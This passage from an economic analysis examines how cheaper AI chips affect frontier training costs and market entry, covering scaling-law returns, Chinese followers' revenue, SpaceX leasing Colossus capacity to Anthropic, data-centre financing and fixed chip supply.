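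These figures imply that the total gain grew about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new method follows the same pattern and halves the compute that a follower needs at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For a leader with ten times as much compute, the method would cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.6, and the leader's effective advantage would grow from tenfold to 23-fold. An average gain of threefold would overstate the follower's gain. Halving the price of chips wouldn't close the gap, because both developers would move up the same curve.

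This probably matters less for today's followers than it sounds. At the first section's illustrative price, 10^16 FLOP costs about one cent and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $18,000. DeepSeek and Moonshot train with hundreds of times more compute than the larger figure. Sanderson and colleagues say mixture of experts helps most above 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $140,000, and DeepSeek used it successfully in DeepSeek-V3. Followers also already have the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the gain from adding mixture of experts stays at about twofold at any amount of compute when measured against an ordinary transformer rather than an LSTM.

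The experiments were tiny, and the extrapolation does not go past 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning. For a company the size of Moonshot, the bigger risk is in finding the next method. Such a company may have to wait for a leader to show that a method works at scale, and so depends even more on what leaders publish.

### A tenth of the revenue

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two US labs were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year in late August, so the six firms would earn about $10 billion a year if that ratio held. Their income comes from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising.

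Revenue can understate how much customers use a follower's models. If a follower charges a tenth of the leader's price and sells as many tokens, it earns a tenth of the revenue. When another company hosts an open-weight model, the developer may earn nothing, although a leader may have lost a customer. On the other hand, some of the six firms' revenue comes from customers in China who couldn't have bought Claude, so those sales put no pressure on Anthropic's prices.

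A follower can limit what leaders charge without earning much itself, and the limit is tighter on routine work than on work where mistakes are expensive. Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per coding job and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a leader's model succeeds 90 percent of the time. If each failure costs the customer $10, the open model costs $3 per job on average, including failures, and the leader can charge up to $2 per job before the customer switches. If each failure costs $100, the leader can charge up to $11.

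A developer can't easily withdraw weights once it has released them, so this price limit lasts even if the developer goes bankrupt. Free weights also let companies without any training budget sell the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Interconnects notes that Chinese models already undercut American ones on price. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that the question for investors is how well a frontier lab can defend its lead against such rivals.

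So far the leaders have kept much of their pricing power. Anthropic charged the same base price for Fable 5.1 as for the model it replaced, although open-weight models were only months behind. Axios reported that it did make a 75 percent cut to the price of reusing text the model had already processed, which makes long-running tasks cheaper. The cut could be a response to competition or to lower costs. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue over the year suggests that many customers were willing to pay for the better model.

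The followers' finances look much weaker. According to their 2025 filings, MiniMax had spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai about twelve times. A lab must eventually cover its costs to keep competing, though a follower such as Alibaba can fund its models from a much larger business. On this evidence, followers have entered a cheaper market that overlaps with the frontier. They compete with the leaders for routine work and for customers who can wait a few months, but not yet for most of what customers pay for the best model.

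### SpaceX leases its chips to Anthropic

A company can also have enough compute to train frontier models without having a large share of the market. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 and 2 data centres in Memphis to train and run its Grok models. By the end of 2025, the two sites had as much computing power as about 550,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

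That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, and probably more than the six Chinese firms earn from AI in a year. Further deals followed, and Forlini reports that between May and October Anthropic signed up for as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029.

In the single-lab model, a company should lease out a chip when the rent exceeds what the chip would earn by training or serving the company's own models. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the $15 billion covered only that data centre, the rent would be $5.70 an hour for each H100's worth of computing. If the leased part of Colossus 2 added the same amount of computing power, the rent would be about $2.85, still above the $2.35 that one-year H100 contracts cost in March. SpaceX evidently expected to earn less than the rent by using the same chips for Grok.

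Compute alone hadn't made xAI a leader. Grok 4 took an estimated seven to eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Meta also owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI used, though much of it ran Meta's advertising and social media feeds, and it was still spending heavily to catch up. Good methods and paying customers make a chip worth more to Anthropic than to a rival that owns it. Cheaper chips would have lowered xAI's costs without giving it those methods or customers.

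The lease also shows how scarce compute is for a lab that does have customers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and it was willing to pay a direct competitor for more. A newcomer bidding for the same capacity would have had to match that rent.

Being able to lease out chips makes entry less risky for a newcomer with enough capital, because a large cluster can earn money even if its models don't. But 2026 was an unusually good year to rent out chips, and a company that fails when rents are low could lose much more. SpaceX also hasn't given up on the frontier. When it agreed to the first lease, it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, and because it can cancel the lease with 90 days' notice, it could take back the chips if it needed them for Grok.

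## What could stop cheaper chips from raising the bill

SpaceX could charge Anthropic a high rent because leading labs in 2026 wanted more compute than they could get. Cheaper chips can raise the cost of frontier training only while leading labs want more compute, can pay for it and can find chips to buy.

### If returns flatten

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra compute will eventually improve the best models so little that developers with small, fixed budgets nearly catch up. It compares two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold. If better methods are counted as extra compute, the small developer's compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's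 14-fold.

A standard scaling law turns compute, C, into loss:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each doubling of compute removes about 10 percent of the loss above that level, so the leader, which approaches it first, soon has little left to gain.

| Years | Leader's spending per model | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
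| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.119 | 1.917 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.735 | 1.702 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years. A $1,000 model was state of the art in about 2017, so on these numbers the leader's advantage peaked around 2020. A 2026 research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy therefore suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. But the timing is uncertain, because with the exponent from an older scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

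Chips account for only about a quarter of the small developer's progress, and better methods account for the rest. If the price of compute halved once, both developers would have twice as much compute, and the gap between them would shrink by about 10 percent.

The model takes the leader's spending as given, but it gives some indication of how a price cut would affect that spending. If customers paid in proportion to reductions in loss, value would level off as in the single-lab model. With an exponent of 0.155, halving the price would then cut the leader's bill by about 9 percent, so cheaper chips would lower the cost of frontier training and widen entry.

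### Whether small gaps matter

Even a small difference in loss may matter a lot to customers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. They stress that the amount rises as the gap in loss narrows. But their formula gives only 13 tokens at the widest gap and 79 tokens, a short paragraph, after fifteen years, though a real reader would need more.

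Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. An AI system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but with 98 percent accuracy per step, that falls to 13 percent. When Gundlach and colleagues require several correct benchmark answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They also doubt that their model covers competitive settings, where a slight edge can decide who wins, or AI systems that learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data instead of human text.

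Their own check against real models gave mixed results. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. So users with small budgets were catching up, but it isn't clear whether developers with small budgets were too.

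The same MIT group later narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure with no limit and reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), and very few useful measures grow that slowly. If performance rises with log C, for example, the gap keeps widening because the leader's log C grows faster every year.

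They illustrate this with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The table applies their formulas to a leader and a fixed-budget developer that had the same compute in March 2023.

| March of | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's |
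|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89 percent | 56 percent |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8 percent | 92 percent |
| 2035 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

By 2035, a customer with one-hour tasks would hardly notice which model it used, but one with a project that takes a person a year could use only the leader's. These figures extend a trend far beyond any task METR has tested, so they are more useful as an illustration of the logic than as a forecast for the 2030s. Even where the gap eventually closes, it widens first, and the leader could earn a great deal in the meantime.

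### Capability growth so far

AI capabilities have not levelled off yet. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The trend that Fogelson and colleagues used gives about four hours for April 2026, when Anthropic published the model's system card.

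By contrast, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. But the fitted curve levels off near 95 percent, and any test with a maximum score will show a similar flattening.

Acceleration doesn't prove that returns to compute are holding steady. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, so new training methods may have raised capabilities while gains from the older kind of scaling were leveling off.

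Followers also hadn't started to catch up with the leaders by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind since October 2025. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is only a loose test of the MIT model, because the companies behind those models don't have fixed budgets.

Revenue is the most relevant measure for leaders' spending, and Fogelson and colleagues also single it out. If revenue stopped growing with compute, the leaders would have little reason to keep outspending everyone else. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so the company doesn't seem to be near that point.

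### If money runs short

A lab may want more compute than anyone will finance. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so cloud companies and their lenders usually have to pay for the data centres first.

Epoch AI found that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 percent a year between GPT-4's release and early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23 percent a year. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon was already close to that point in the spring. The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion over twelve months, from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30 percent.

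A company can spend more than its cash flow and still be profitable, because accounting profits spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. All five companies were still profitable. They can keep building by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds.

Investors have been willing to lend for the labs' data centres too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $15.2 billion of this pays for five data centres, and another $34.5 billion pays for a separate company to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of any remaining loss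 on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. The largest group of lenders it protects, with $24 billion at stake, receives 5.75 percent interest, while unprotected lenders receive 8.5 percent. At the higher rate, that $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. The promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Still, a newcomer without such a partner would probably pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. Financing may well limit newcomers sooner.

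### Why fourfold growth can't last

The leading labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only while there are chips left to take from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running.

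OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled each year, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. But the computing power of chips sold has recently grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate instead, the two labs would need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029.

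After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, quadrupling compute every year requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the large cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

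Cheaper chips would delay the problem without solving it. At fourfold annual growth, halving the price of all compute is worth six months.

### What a capped budget does

When leaders reach the limit of what they can finance, cheaper chips let them get more compute without raising their bill, as with the single lab on a fixed budget. The effect on entry depends on whether followers have also reached their limits. If followers' budgets are fixed too, they stay as far behind in compute as before. But if only the leader has hit its limit, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and triples its spending every year matches the leader's budget in about two years. A general shortage of money would help newcomers less, since lenders would probably favour labs with large revenues and powerful partners.

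A cap on spending would also slow progress at the frontier. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better methods depend on investment in compute, and derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. With a flat budget, training compute would grow 49 percent a year instead of fivefold, about a quarter of the current pace on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon would then take more than two years to double, instead of the current seven months.

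Their model rules out rapid progress from software alone. If AI can speed up research without much extra compute, as Kaplan thinks possible, the slowdown would be milder. If it can't, the frontier would move more slowly, and followers would have more time to match each frontier AI model before the next appeared.

### If chip supply is fixed

Suppose chipmakers can deliver only a million chips this year, and buyers would take exactly that many at $30,000 each. If the makers cut the price to $15,000, buyers want more chips, but there are still only a million. Whoever gets the chips saves the $15 billion that the makers lose in revenue, but buyers as a group get no more compute.

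Cloud companies may keep the savings from cheaper chips instead of passing them on to the labs. Epoch AI found that the five large cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the example, a cloud company with an allocation of 400,000 chips would save $6 billion, but it would have no reason to lower its rental prices while labs were competing for scarce capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so their bills would stay about the same.

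A lab that did get discounted chips could keep the saving or use it to outbid others for more chips. If several leading labs bid this way, chip rents would rise until much of the saving was gone, and the labs' extra compute would have to come from someone else, perhaps a newcomer. Leading labs could also move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between training and serving customers in 2025, so it has plenty to move, but it would lose sales.

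A better chip, unlike a discount, increases the supply of compute. If a new generation does twice as much work per chip, a million chips provide twice as much compute as before, and rents can fall.

### How tight supply is

Chip output is growing. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The fixed-supply case applies when makers can't increase output further in response to a price cut, at least for a year or so. A lower price also gives them less reason to expand.

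Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how fast supply and demand are growing. It estimates that if all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been running a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have generated 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, 6 billion for requests typical of coding agents, and 500 million for very long ones. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, judging by Google's traffic and by how much software engineers at companies such as Meta use AI.

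Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. For typical coding-agent requests, demand would therefore overtake capacity within five months if the high estimate is right, or after about three years if the low one is. The comparison is rough because Blackwell chips make up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power and nobody knows how much of the demand is for large models.

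Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive in a chip shortage and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Many followers sell cheaper models, so they could gain customers, but they would need chips to serve them. Token prices nonetheless fell sharply in 2026, perhaps because more efficient models and software kept the shortage from affecting most users.

The table summarises what a price cut does in each case.

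| Condition | Leaders' spending | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Returns flatten | Falls slightly | Widens, except where customers still pay for small advantages |
| Only the leaders run short of money | Stays flat but buys more compute | Widens as followers' budgets catch up |
| Every lab runs short of money | Stays flat but buys more compute | Changes little at the frontier, though older capabilities get cheaper |
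| Supply is fixed and leaders rent | Stays about the same | Changes little |
| Supply is fixed and leaders get discounted chips | Falls, unless they use the saving to outbid others | Narrows if they outbid newcomers |
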